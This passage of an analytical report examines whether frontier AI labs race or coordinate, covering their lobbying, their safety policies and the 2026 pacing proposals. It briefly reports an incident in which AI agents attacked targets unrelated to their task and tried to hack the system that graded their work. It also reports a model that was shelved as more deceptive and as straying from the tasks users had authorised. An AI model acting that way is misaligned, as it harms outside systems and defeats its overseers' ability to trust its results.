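The industry is also divided over chip exports. Amodei said in September 2025 that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, chief of the chipmaker AMD, replied that America also had a chance to spread its technology around the world, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). A trade council that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has also opposed tighter controls. AI Now acknowledges that the arms race has become a "double-edged sword" for companies such as Nvidia and Oracle, which lose sales when the government takes the race seriously.

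### Whether the splits refute coordination on growth

The record since 2025 contradicts the broad form of coordination on growth, in which the labs resist outside limits together. Anthropic opposed the moratorium, supported SB 53 and funded a group that works against a network backed by its largest rival's president. Labs with a firm common position would not spend millions working against each other.

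A narrower version of the argument for tacit coordination still holds, because the labs disagreed mainly about oversight and, for a long time, hardly at all about expansion. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require disclosure, but neither limits how much computing power a lab may use or how quickly it may improve its models, so Anthropic could support both and still favour more power stations and data centres. SB 1047 came closer to affecting the pace of development than any other state measure the labs fought over, and no lab except perhaps Musk's supported it without reservations.

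The labs clearly share support for expansion, but the public record of their lobbying is as consistent with separate interests as with coordination. A lab that needs electricity will ask for it whatever its rivals want, and a lab with customers in every state will dislike following fifty sets of rules. To show coordination, investigators would need further evidence, such as labs drafting a position together through a trade association, or one lab giving up a policy it preferred in return for another's support.

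By the summer of 2026, the disagreement had shifted toward the pace of development. In July, Amodei called for mandatory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed (Quartz, 2026). Unlike a requirement to publish safety plans, such tests could delay a release.

### The charge that Anthropic wants to shut out rivals

Sacks offers a different explanation for Anthropic's break with the rest of the industry. On 14 October 2025 he accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that he also held it mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. Sacks was replying to a post in which Clark called AI a "real and mysterious creature". In August 2026 he added that a regulator for AI would be like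 the DMV, the American driving-licence agency notorious for its queues. He argued that American models would have to wait for approval while Chinese models would not.

Jon Decker, who runs the campaign group American Commitment, argued in the Washington Examiner's *Don't let government pick winners and losers on AI* (2026) that new industries often oppose regulation until their leading companies grow large and then discover that rules can keep competitors out.

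Regulation can give larger companies an advantage over smaller ones. If complying with a law costs every company $5 million a year, that is 1 percent of revenue for a company with sales of $500 million, but only 0.07 percent for one with sales of $7 billion, roughly Anthropic's annual rate in October 2025. The larger company might gain more from its smaller rival's difficulty than it pays to comply.

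Amodei mainly answers that Anthropic asked for exemptions that protect small companies. He argues that SB 53 applies to Anthropic but not to start-ups, and that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them are Anthropic's customers. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that Amodei went further in August 2026, saying that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow frontier companies while helping smaller ones, and that he wanted rules that leave room for open-weight models. Kahn largely sides with Amodei and compares AI companies to restaurants. Big chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

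The exemptions are strong evidence against the claim that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups, because a company seeking protection from start-ups would be unlikely to ask for them to be exempt. But the exemptions don't fully refute the claim, because a rival just above the threshold would still spend a larger share of its revenue on compliance than Anthropic, and a start-up that grows quickly will eventually cross the threshold.

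Anthropic's foreign policy proposals would help it more directly. Besides chip controls, Amodei has called for a crackdown on distillation, in which a company trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company Alibaba of distilling its models on a large scale. Both measures would weaken the Chinese companies whose cheap models compete with Anthropic's. But Anthropic has also given up revenue by refusing to serve companies under Chinese control, and chip controls cost Nvidia, one of its investors, sales. Decker describes the companies that would lose these exports as Anthropic's competitors, but Nvidia, the best known of them, is Anthropic's supplier.

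Transformer describes Sacks as an investor in several technology companies, including xAI, which competes with Anthropic. Neither man's interests prove his argument wrong, and Amodei could sincerely want a rule that also helps his company.

Sacks and critics of the industry mean opposite things by regulatory capture. Sacks means that Anthropic wants rules strict enough to keep others out, while the AI Accountability Lab means that large companies weaken or avoid rules that would restrain them. The difference matters for explaining the labs' speed. If Sacks is right, Anthropic is using politics to compete with its rivals. If Anthropic is right, it is accepting a burden that most of its industry has resisted. In either case, it is not helping the other labs keep regulation away.

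## What labs and their staff say about rivals

Labs often cite their rivals to explain their speed. The credibility of this explanation depends on what a lab gains by giving it and what it would lose if the explanation proved false. A lab risks little in a speech or an essay. It risks more in a written safety policy, because critics can hold it to the policy. False statements to investors or in court can bring legal penalties. Private messages carry less legal risk, but their writers usually don't expect the public to read them and so have less reason to try to look good.

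A lab benefits from blaming competition for its pace even if competition isn't the cause. The lab can justify work it calls dangerous by arguing that stopping would achieve nothing. It can also argue for rules that bind its rivals too, and reassure investors that caution won't make it fall behind. Statements against a lab's interest are more informative. If an executive admitted that the lab would move just as fast without rivals, the admission would be credible because it would give up the lab's best excuse.

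### Offers to slow down if others do

In June 2026 Anthropic published an essay on AI systems that design their own successors. Felstead quotes the company's statement that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic argued that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create the wider deliberation that was missing.

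Such an offer commits a lab to little while nobody can meet its conditions. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, points out that both companies called for a global slowdown in the same fortnight that they released new flagship models and filed for stock market listings. A lab would behave this way whether it sincerely preferred a joint slowdown but felt unable to act alone, or only wanted credit for caution.

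In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in large training runs, with no means of checking that labs complied. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no lab paused. Felstead argues that this was because no lab could be confident the others would follow, though labs that didn't want to stop would have ignored the letter too. Felstead also suggests that each lab may think itself more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going, in which case concern for safety would be a reason to race.

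### The employees' statement

In July 2026, AI company employees complained in *Pacing the Frontier* of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories included some of the people who set their companies' pace, among them Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Two days after publication, there were 1,273 verified signatories, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026). They also included employees of xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI.

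More than 1,200 AI workers at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause but were worried about how the technology was advancing (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

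The executives who signed had the same motives as any lab for blaming competition. Ordinary researchers gain less from excusing their employer, although they may want to justify their own work. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that the world was "locked in a deadly race" and that nobody was willing to stop alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary. He also wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

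Schulman's reason makes sense if the labs are in a stag hunt. A thousand researchers who privately favour a slowdown can't change what the labs expect of each other until those researchers learn that others share their view. The statement is therefore a small, open step towards coordination on restraint. It counts somewhat against the idea that everyone in the industry is committed to growth, but most of the signatories don't decide what their companies lobby for.

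Many outside experts also worry about competition. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 outside experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method. Over three rounds, the experts rated 24 risks, gave their reasons anonymously, and could revise their ratings after reading what others had written. The method is meant to reduce deference to prominent colleagues and clear up disagreements caused only by misunderstood definitions.

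Assuming that governments and companies took no further measures against AI risks, the experts gave "competitive dynamics" an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest score. They estimated a 16.6 percent chance (95 percent confidence interval: 12.0 to 21.6) that competition would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, within five years. The estimate fell to between 5 and 10 percent if companies and governments took pragmatic precautions, so the experts apparently thought that much of the danger was avoidable.

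The study by Saeri and colleagues reports expert opinions about harm and does not measure how much of the labs' speed comes from rivalry. They defined the risk as competition in an AI "race" between developers or "state-like actors", so they assumed there is a race and grouped companies with countries. The study is a good reason to take racing seriously as a risk, but it is weak evidence that racing sets the pace of development.

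### Promises about rivals in written policies

Several labs have written down how their conduct would depend on their rivals. These documents are the closest thing to a published reaction function. Most concern safeguards, and affect the pace of development only because safeguards take time to build.

In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. It was worried that the last stage of work on AGI would become a race without time for adequate precautions. OpenAI left the details to be settled case by case, but gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

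In Fudenberg and colleagues' patent-race model, the trailing firm also quits, but it does so to save money. OpenAI promised to quit for safety, even if it still had a chance of winning. A weakness of the promise is that OpenAI decides whether a rival is close enough and careful enough, so it could distrust every rival and keep competing without breaking the promise.

Later policies let a lab do less if its rivals do less. In February 2025 Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework and recommended some of its precautions to the whole industry, because they would protect society only if every relevant developer took them. It warned that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

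OpenAI added a more specific clause that April, announcing that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Those requirements, set out in its *Preparedness Framework*, bar OpenAI from deploying a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, they also require safeguards during development. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's.

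Under the last condition, two labs with this clause could not lower their standards step by step in response to each other, because neither could go below the other. A single careless lab without the clause could still lead both to drop to just above its own level. The promised public acknowledgement is useful because it would let outsiders see what a rival had done before OpenAI relaxed its rules.

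OpenAI has since decided to replace its Preparedness Framework. On 28 May 2026, when it published a separate framework for complying with new laws, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In July its models broke into Hugging Face, and outside experts told Nolan that the episode may have crossed the "Critical" threshold. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting the framework by 18 August, after determining that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached that threshold for cybersecurity. It released GPT-6 Astra 16 days later.

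### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains the most detailed statement of how a lab would respond to its rivals. The original 2023 version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. A footnote to the October 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

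Anthropic withdrew the promise on 24 February 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company blamed a "collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others went on without strong precautions, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations alone.

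Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that Anthropic would not help anyone if it alone stopped training models. Semafor noted that the chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in particular situations once it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model. The table compares these commitments with what two imaginary labs would do, one that always races and one that holds back whenever its rivals do.

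| Situation | Anthropic's commitment | A lab that always races | A lab that holds back if others do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead | May ease off, since its lead is safe | Slows down |
| Strong evidence that all competitors at this level can contain catastrophic risk | Match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary | Keeps going if the prize is worth the risk | Slows down to match |
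| A competitor is close and careless, or its precautions are unknown | No commitment to delay | Keeps going | Keeps going |

The commitment for a clear leader resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a team with a wide lead has room to take full precautions. The normal state of the industry is probably a close race with a careless or secretive rival, in which both imaginary labs would act the same way. They would clearly differ only in the middle row's situation, where Anthropic has promised to hold back, so its statements suggest conditional restraint more than unconditional racing. But the promise requires strong evidence about every competitor that has such a model or soon will, so one secretive lab would be enough to keep it from taking effect. The company also concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

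A lab that only wanted to build early might write the same clauses, because they sound cautious but let it continue in most circumstances. The clauses are therefore good evidence that labs want their obligations to depend on what their rivals do, but much weaker evidence of their reasons for wanting this.

Anthropic previously planned to pause whether or not most of its rivals did, and it now plans to do so mainly if they slow down too or are far behind. If both plans were sincere, the change is racing as defined here, because the company would skip a pause that it would otherwise have taken. Anthropic gave up the commitment because of what rivals might do, while acknowledging that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while reckless ones continued, "has not yet arisen". It may also have found the old commitment too burdensome and cited competition because that was a more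 respectable reason.

Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. His complaint shows that abandoning a written policy does some harm to a lab, but Anthropic evidently found that harm bearable. Anthropic also covers its duties under laws such as SB 53 in separate documents, so regulators would probably find it harder to enforce the policy's clauses about rivals.

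Later revisions made Anthropic's response less mechanical. In April 2026 the company added that it might pause even in situations the appendix did not cover. By July it had written in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. Anthropic still listed this version as current on 2 December. In its roadmap of 19 October, the company also promised a policy framework on the speed of AI research by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

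### When the clauses take effect

Anthropic's promises about competitors depend on its definition of "highly capable", which it also changed. In February the term described a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Under the July version, the company reaches the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation could plausibly account for much of a doubling in the rate of progress and further acceleration is likely.

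Doubling here means making two years' normal progress in one. Suppose computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, multiplying "effective" computing power by nine. Two such years in one would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81. Anthropic specified in July that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told US securities regulators that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. METR had calculated from Anthropic's unpublished figures that progress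 by mid-July was 1.97 times the baseline rate, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not met the threshold by then.

Anthropic could have avoided this announcement by reading its own definition more narrowly, so the July revision is harder to dismiss as a way of escaping the policy. In November the company was still "evaluating the implications". If it continues without delay, under its own rules that would mean it believes either that a competitor is close behind or that it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Outsiders can't easily check either belief, because the forecasts behind the determination are largely secret.

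### What Anthropic told investors

The November statement amended the prospectus that Anthropic had filed in October for its stock market listing. The State of AI observes that talk of catastrophic risk had done the company little harm and even helped its brand, whereas a prospectus is a legal representation to potential investors.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, Anthropic will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. He also concludes that its business plan depends on AI that improves AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals without it.

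Anthropic emphasizes to the public that it would slow down if others did, and to investors that it won't slow down alone. The two statements are roughly consistent, which makes them more believable. But a company risks little by warning about competitors in a prospectus, because shareholders are more likely to sue over a risk it left out than over one it exaggerated.

Some of the other admissions are more clearly against Anthropic's interest, because the company sells itself on safety. According to Zinner, Anthropic warned that it "may lose visibility" into parts of its own research as AI takes over more of the work, and acknowledged that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened. Both admissions support the view that AI is speeding up research, which would be a common cause of the pace across labs.

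Coxon, a departing Anthropic employee, had less reason to defend the company. The State of AI reports that he joined earlier in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, and that he described its safety work as sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving. This is one person's account, but it suggests that pressure from rivals affects work inside the company as well as appearing in its public arguments.

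### Emails and testimony from Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who later started xAI, sued OpenAI in 2024 over its move away from its nonprofit origins. The exhibits include an email that Sam Altman sent Musk in May 2015, before OpenAI existed, saying it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first".

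Altman had no products to defend or regulators to placate when he wrote the email, so it is better evidence of a racing motive than anything he has since said in public. But he was also trying to win the support of a rich man who feared Google's lead in AI, and he may have written the email to appeal to that fear.

In a December 2015 email, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's first recruits, and asked whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. OpenAI was therefore competing for researchers from the start, though the email doesn't show that rivalry sped up anyone's research.

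In September 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two other co-founders, wrote to Musk that they shared his fear that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", but were also afraid of giving Musk himself that much control. The founders plainly minded a great deal about a rival winning, for reasons beyond money. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take more risks the more they mind this.

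Sutskever testified in an October 2025 deposition in the case that OpenAI's directors discussed a merger with Anthropic after they dismissed Altman in November 2023. Anthropic's leaders would have taken charge. Sutskever opposed the idea, and the merger did not happen. A merger would have ended the race between the two labs, but a crisis over who should run OpenAI prompted the talks, so they are not evidence that either company wanted to slow down.

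These emails are exhibits, which lawyers choose to help their side, and they come from the founders of a single lab, years before it had a product. They are strong evidence that OpenAI was founded partly out of fear of a rival. Altman's internal "code red" memo of 2025, which responded to Google's Gemini 3, is more relevant to OpenAI's pace today.

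## The 2026 proposals to slow down and what followed

On 12 September 2026, the heads of all four leading labs publicly endorsed slower development. Until then, each lab could explain its speed by pointing to rivals that showed no sign of slowing down. If competition had been pushing the labs to move faster than any of them wanted, they now had a chance to slow down. The next twelve weeks are therefore the closest thing to a natural experiment on what sets their pace.

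The episode was a flawed experiment. In a good one, an outside event changes one thing for some firms but not for others. Here the labs made the change themselves, all at the same time, while politicians were threatening to crack down on AI. Chinese labs did not join them, but US limits on chip exports make those labs a poor comparison group. Twelve weeks is also short for an industry where building a model takes months.

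### Nine hours on a Saturday

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time, according to Berkowitz. An hour later Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI and had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

Amodei's two reasons for slowing down were AI's growing role in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded their work. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

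Amodei also explained why he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023. He argued that the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, and compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. With today's models, he said, an extra year or two of work could greatly reduce the danger. This complicates the racing explanation because, if he describes his earlier views accurately, Anthropic would not have wanted to pause in 2023 even if every rival had agreed to.

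His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, employee-like access so they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that without China, the democracies can slow down only as much as their companies' lead allows.

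Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for other labs to do the same. Admitting them doesn't slow a lab down, so Anthropic loses little ground to its rivals. Their access could still make restraint easier, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest, by letting rivals learn of each other's progress.

Altman called the evaluators "a great idea" and wrote that OpenAI would match this commitment. The blogger Manton Reece reprinted his reply in a post with the same title as the employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. One lab had followed another within three hours, but on a measure that required little sacrifice. Four days later, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that nobody had named a forthcoming model that would be delayed as a result.

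### The talks behind the statements

The endorsements followed earlier talks among the companies. On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had discussed creating such a body before Amodei's essay appeared. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* describes an earlier attempt by the two closest rivals to cooperate.

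Three of the four endorsements are therefore not independent judgements. Musk was the first to agree with Amodei, but his company does not appear in these reports, so a lab's leader could evidently endorse the idea without having taken part in the talks.

Lehane saw no need for an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety, whereas Amodei expected some forms of coordination to be legally difficult. They were probably thinking of different kinds of coordination. Sharing safety tests is very different from jointly limiting the speed of development, which the subscribers suing the labs accuse them of doing.

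By October the talks did cover speed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman took OpenAI's employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that the company will find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree. If the labs slow down together after such discussions, they will probably do so by explicit agreement rather than tacit coordination. Explicit agreement would improve their chances, since groups of four in the experiments rarely held back when they couldn't talk but often did once they could.

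### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to use it on the same day.

The accord calls for four layers of control:

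1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the process and receives reports from everyone involved.

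The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but they accepted no limit on speed and no new legal duty. Gan's model predicts that the accord will not slow the race because it does not limit speed. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei described the accord to journalists as only "a start", while Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

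Of all the events after 12 September, the accord best fits coordination on growth. Rivals met and jointly accepted duties that need not delay a model, and the government left them to regulate themselves. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that Trump also backed more data centres. Nvidia's signature supports this reading too, because a company that sells AI chips would have had good reason to refuse a limit on how fast the labs could expand.

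But the labs did not choose these terms freely. Two weeks earlier Trump had dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity's existence as "a hoax", and he opposed imposing any guardrails. A lab that wanted a strict limit on speed might have signed the accord anyway because it could get nothing stricter from him.

### Two plans on 30 November

Anthropic and OpenAI both published more ambitious plans on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors), and pacing of the frontier. The first three mostly let outsiders see what a lab is doing, and only the last two directly target its speed. Amodei still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

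Amodei also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes both passages with approval. On both points, Amodei asked for more outside control than the White House had proposed in March.

In the essay, Amodei concedes that Anthropic's success adds to the speed he wants to reduce. He calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which a company adopts good practices and market pressure leads its rivals to copy them. He tells new recruits to inform the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. The strategy works best for the leading company, he writes, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". One likely reason is that rivals try to catch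 up.

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so draws others into both races. Amodei says a company can set an example from second place, though less powerfully. Anthropic could therefore give up some of its lead without giving up the strategy. Amodei writes that it has often sacrificed revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission, and Mowshowitz accepts that this is sometimes true.

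Altman and Brockman signed the other plan, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They consider it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that, under their proposal, labs would agree on these limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

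Unlike Amodei's speed limit, a ceiling of this kind does not slow a lab that is still below it, and a lab whose safeguards are ready in time never has to stop. Altman and Brockman also praise competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, so they do not seem to want the race to end. Their plan could still weaken the race, because a lab gains less from reaching a ceiling first if it must then wait for its safeguards.

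The shared date is parallel conduct, which usually does little to settle whether firms coordinated. The two labs had been in contact for months and may have planned it. But each also had a reason not to let the other define pacing on its own, which could explain the timing without a plan.

### Finding a common yardstick

A shared limit needs a measure that every lab accepts. Pachocki had proposed one when he published OpenAI's pretraining losses in November. In Kaplan's summary, labs would individually adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

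Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, but he saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists two besides the omission of reinforcement learning: a lab can shift its loss figure by changing how it trains or tests the model, and a limit on loss would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which could be the more dangerous way to make progress.

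Models with about the same loss can differ in capability. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had similar losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. A model with a higher loss can even be more capable than one with a lower loss. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and scored 137, whereas o3 had a loss of about 0.902 and scored 149. If the labs had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the agreement would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed o3.

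Each lab also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast two labs are improving but can't tell which is ahead. Setting a common ceiling would require the labs to use the same test.

OpenAI and Anthropic did give each other information about their progress, which makes restraint easier to monitor. Kaplan noted that labs rarely share such data and described Anthropic's disclosure as a response in kind to OpenAI's. The exchange is the best evidence so far that the labs are moving towards coordination on restraint, although a lab can also use a rival's figures to judge how hard it must compete.

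Anthropic had been less open a month earlier, when it redacted key evidence from METR's assessment of its research, though METR had secured the right to disclose that it had done so. Embedded evaluators will face the same problem, because they can reassure a rival only with what the lab lets them publish.

### What a slowdown would look like from outside

Outsiders cannot see research directly, but a large slowdown would have visible side effects. In Gan's model, a joint 12-month delay would require three labs to cut research from 50 to 7.7 percent of their computing power. With safety work fixed at 5 percent, the share used to serve customers would rise from 45 to about 87 percent. Users would probably notice the extra capacity through lower prices, faster answers or looser usage limits. The labs would also have less need to raise money for expansion.

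The table compares such signs with the position in early December.

| Sign of a real slowdown | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A lab holds back a model for safety reasons | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September |
| Rivals respond by delaying their own models | Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September; Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November |
| Measures of progress level off | They kept improving quickly |
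| Computing power moves from research to customers or safety | Unknown |
| Labs raise less money | OpenAI sought at least $30 billion |

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, is the strongest sign of restraint. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) quotes OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. It was reportedly more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

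The delay was short, though. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*), at most 60 days later than it had planned to release a new Astra. At least 59 days passed between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with an average of 35 days between OpenAI's flagship launches in the first half of the year. If OpenAI launched models at random with that average, about 19 percent of the gaps would be at least 59 days, so the gap alone would not show that OpenAI had changed its policy.

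OpenAI also had its own reasons to hold the model back. Companies are unlikely to pay for an agent that deceives them, and another incident like the one at Hugging Face would have been very damaging. The decision is good evidence that safety tests can delay a launch at OpenAI even when rivals are close behind. It is weak evidence of coordination, because OpenAI could have made it without any understanding between the labs.

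OpenAI's rivals did not visibly follow its restraint. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon two days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. That was too soon for the launch to have been a response, but Google could have postponed the announcement if it had wanted to match OpenAI. Anthropic had more than a month to react before it released Claude Fable 5.2. These launches are evidence against tacit coordination on restraint.

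The pace of research is harder to judge. OpenAI's published losses were still falling at the faster rate in November. That month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also found that public models were quickly getting better at the skills used in AI research. But a model released in November may get most of its abilities from work done before 12 September, so these results would look much the same if the labs had slowed their research that autumn.

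Later measurements could be more informative. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a first snapshot of how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The company expects these numbers to change if the labs coordinate on pacing, which implies the labs had not yet coordinated. If the division of computing power stays the same after the labs announce a joint slowdown, outsiders will have good reason to doubt the announcement.

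The labs' financial plans showed little sign of restraint. On the day of the White House accord, OpenAI presented new products for more independent AI agents. It was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and a leaked prospectus set out Anthropic's path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. Altman had postponed OpenAI's stock market listing, saying the company should first be able to make confident decisions about safety. The delay would not slow research if private investors supplied the money instead.

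By early December, outsiders could see no slowdown in research, and the only clear delay to a release came from one lab acting alone. This is consistent with a race that public statements were too weak to stop, as the experiments on price announcements would suggest. But it is equally consistent with labs wanting the technology early for their own reasons and endorsing a slowdown because they gave up little by doing so.

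### Relief from a race

The most favourable interpretation is that the labs meant what they said. Each wanted to slow down but did not dare to do it alone, and Amodei's essay gave them a way to start together. They would need to build trust before slowing down, so little visible change in twelve weeks would not be surprising. The evaluators inside the labs and the exchange of loss curves fit this account well.

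This interpretation predicts that the labs will slow down once they can verify each other's conduct and the law allows them to act together. It would be strongly confirmed if each lab then moved computing power out of capability research and kept it out for as long as its rivals did the same. It would fail if evaluators were working in all four labs, the legal obstacles were gone, and the labs still kept finding reasons to carry on. Competition from China would not automatically explain that failure, because Amodei himself argues that the democracies can slow down by the length of their lead.

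### Protecting a lead

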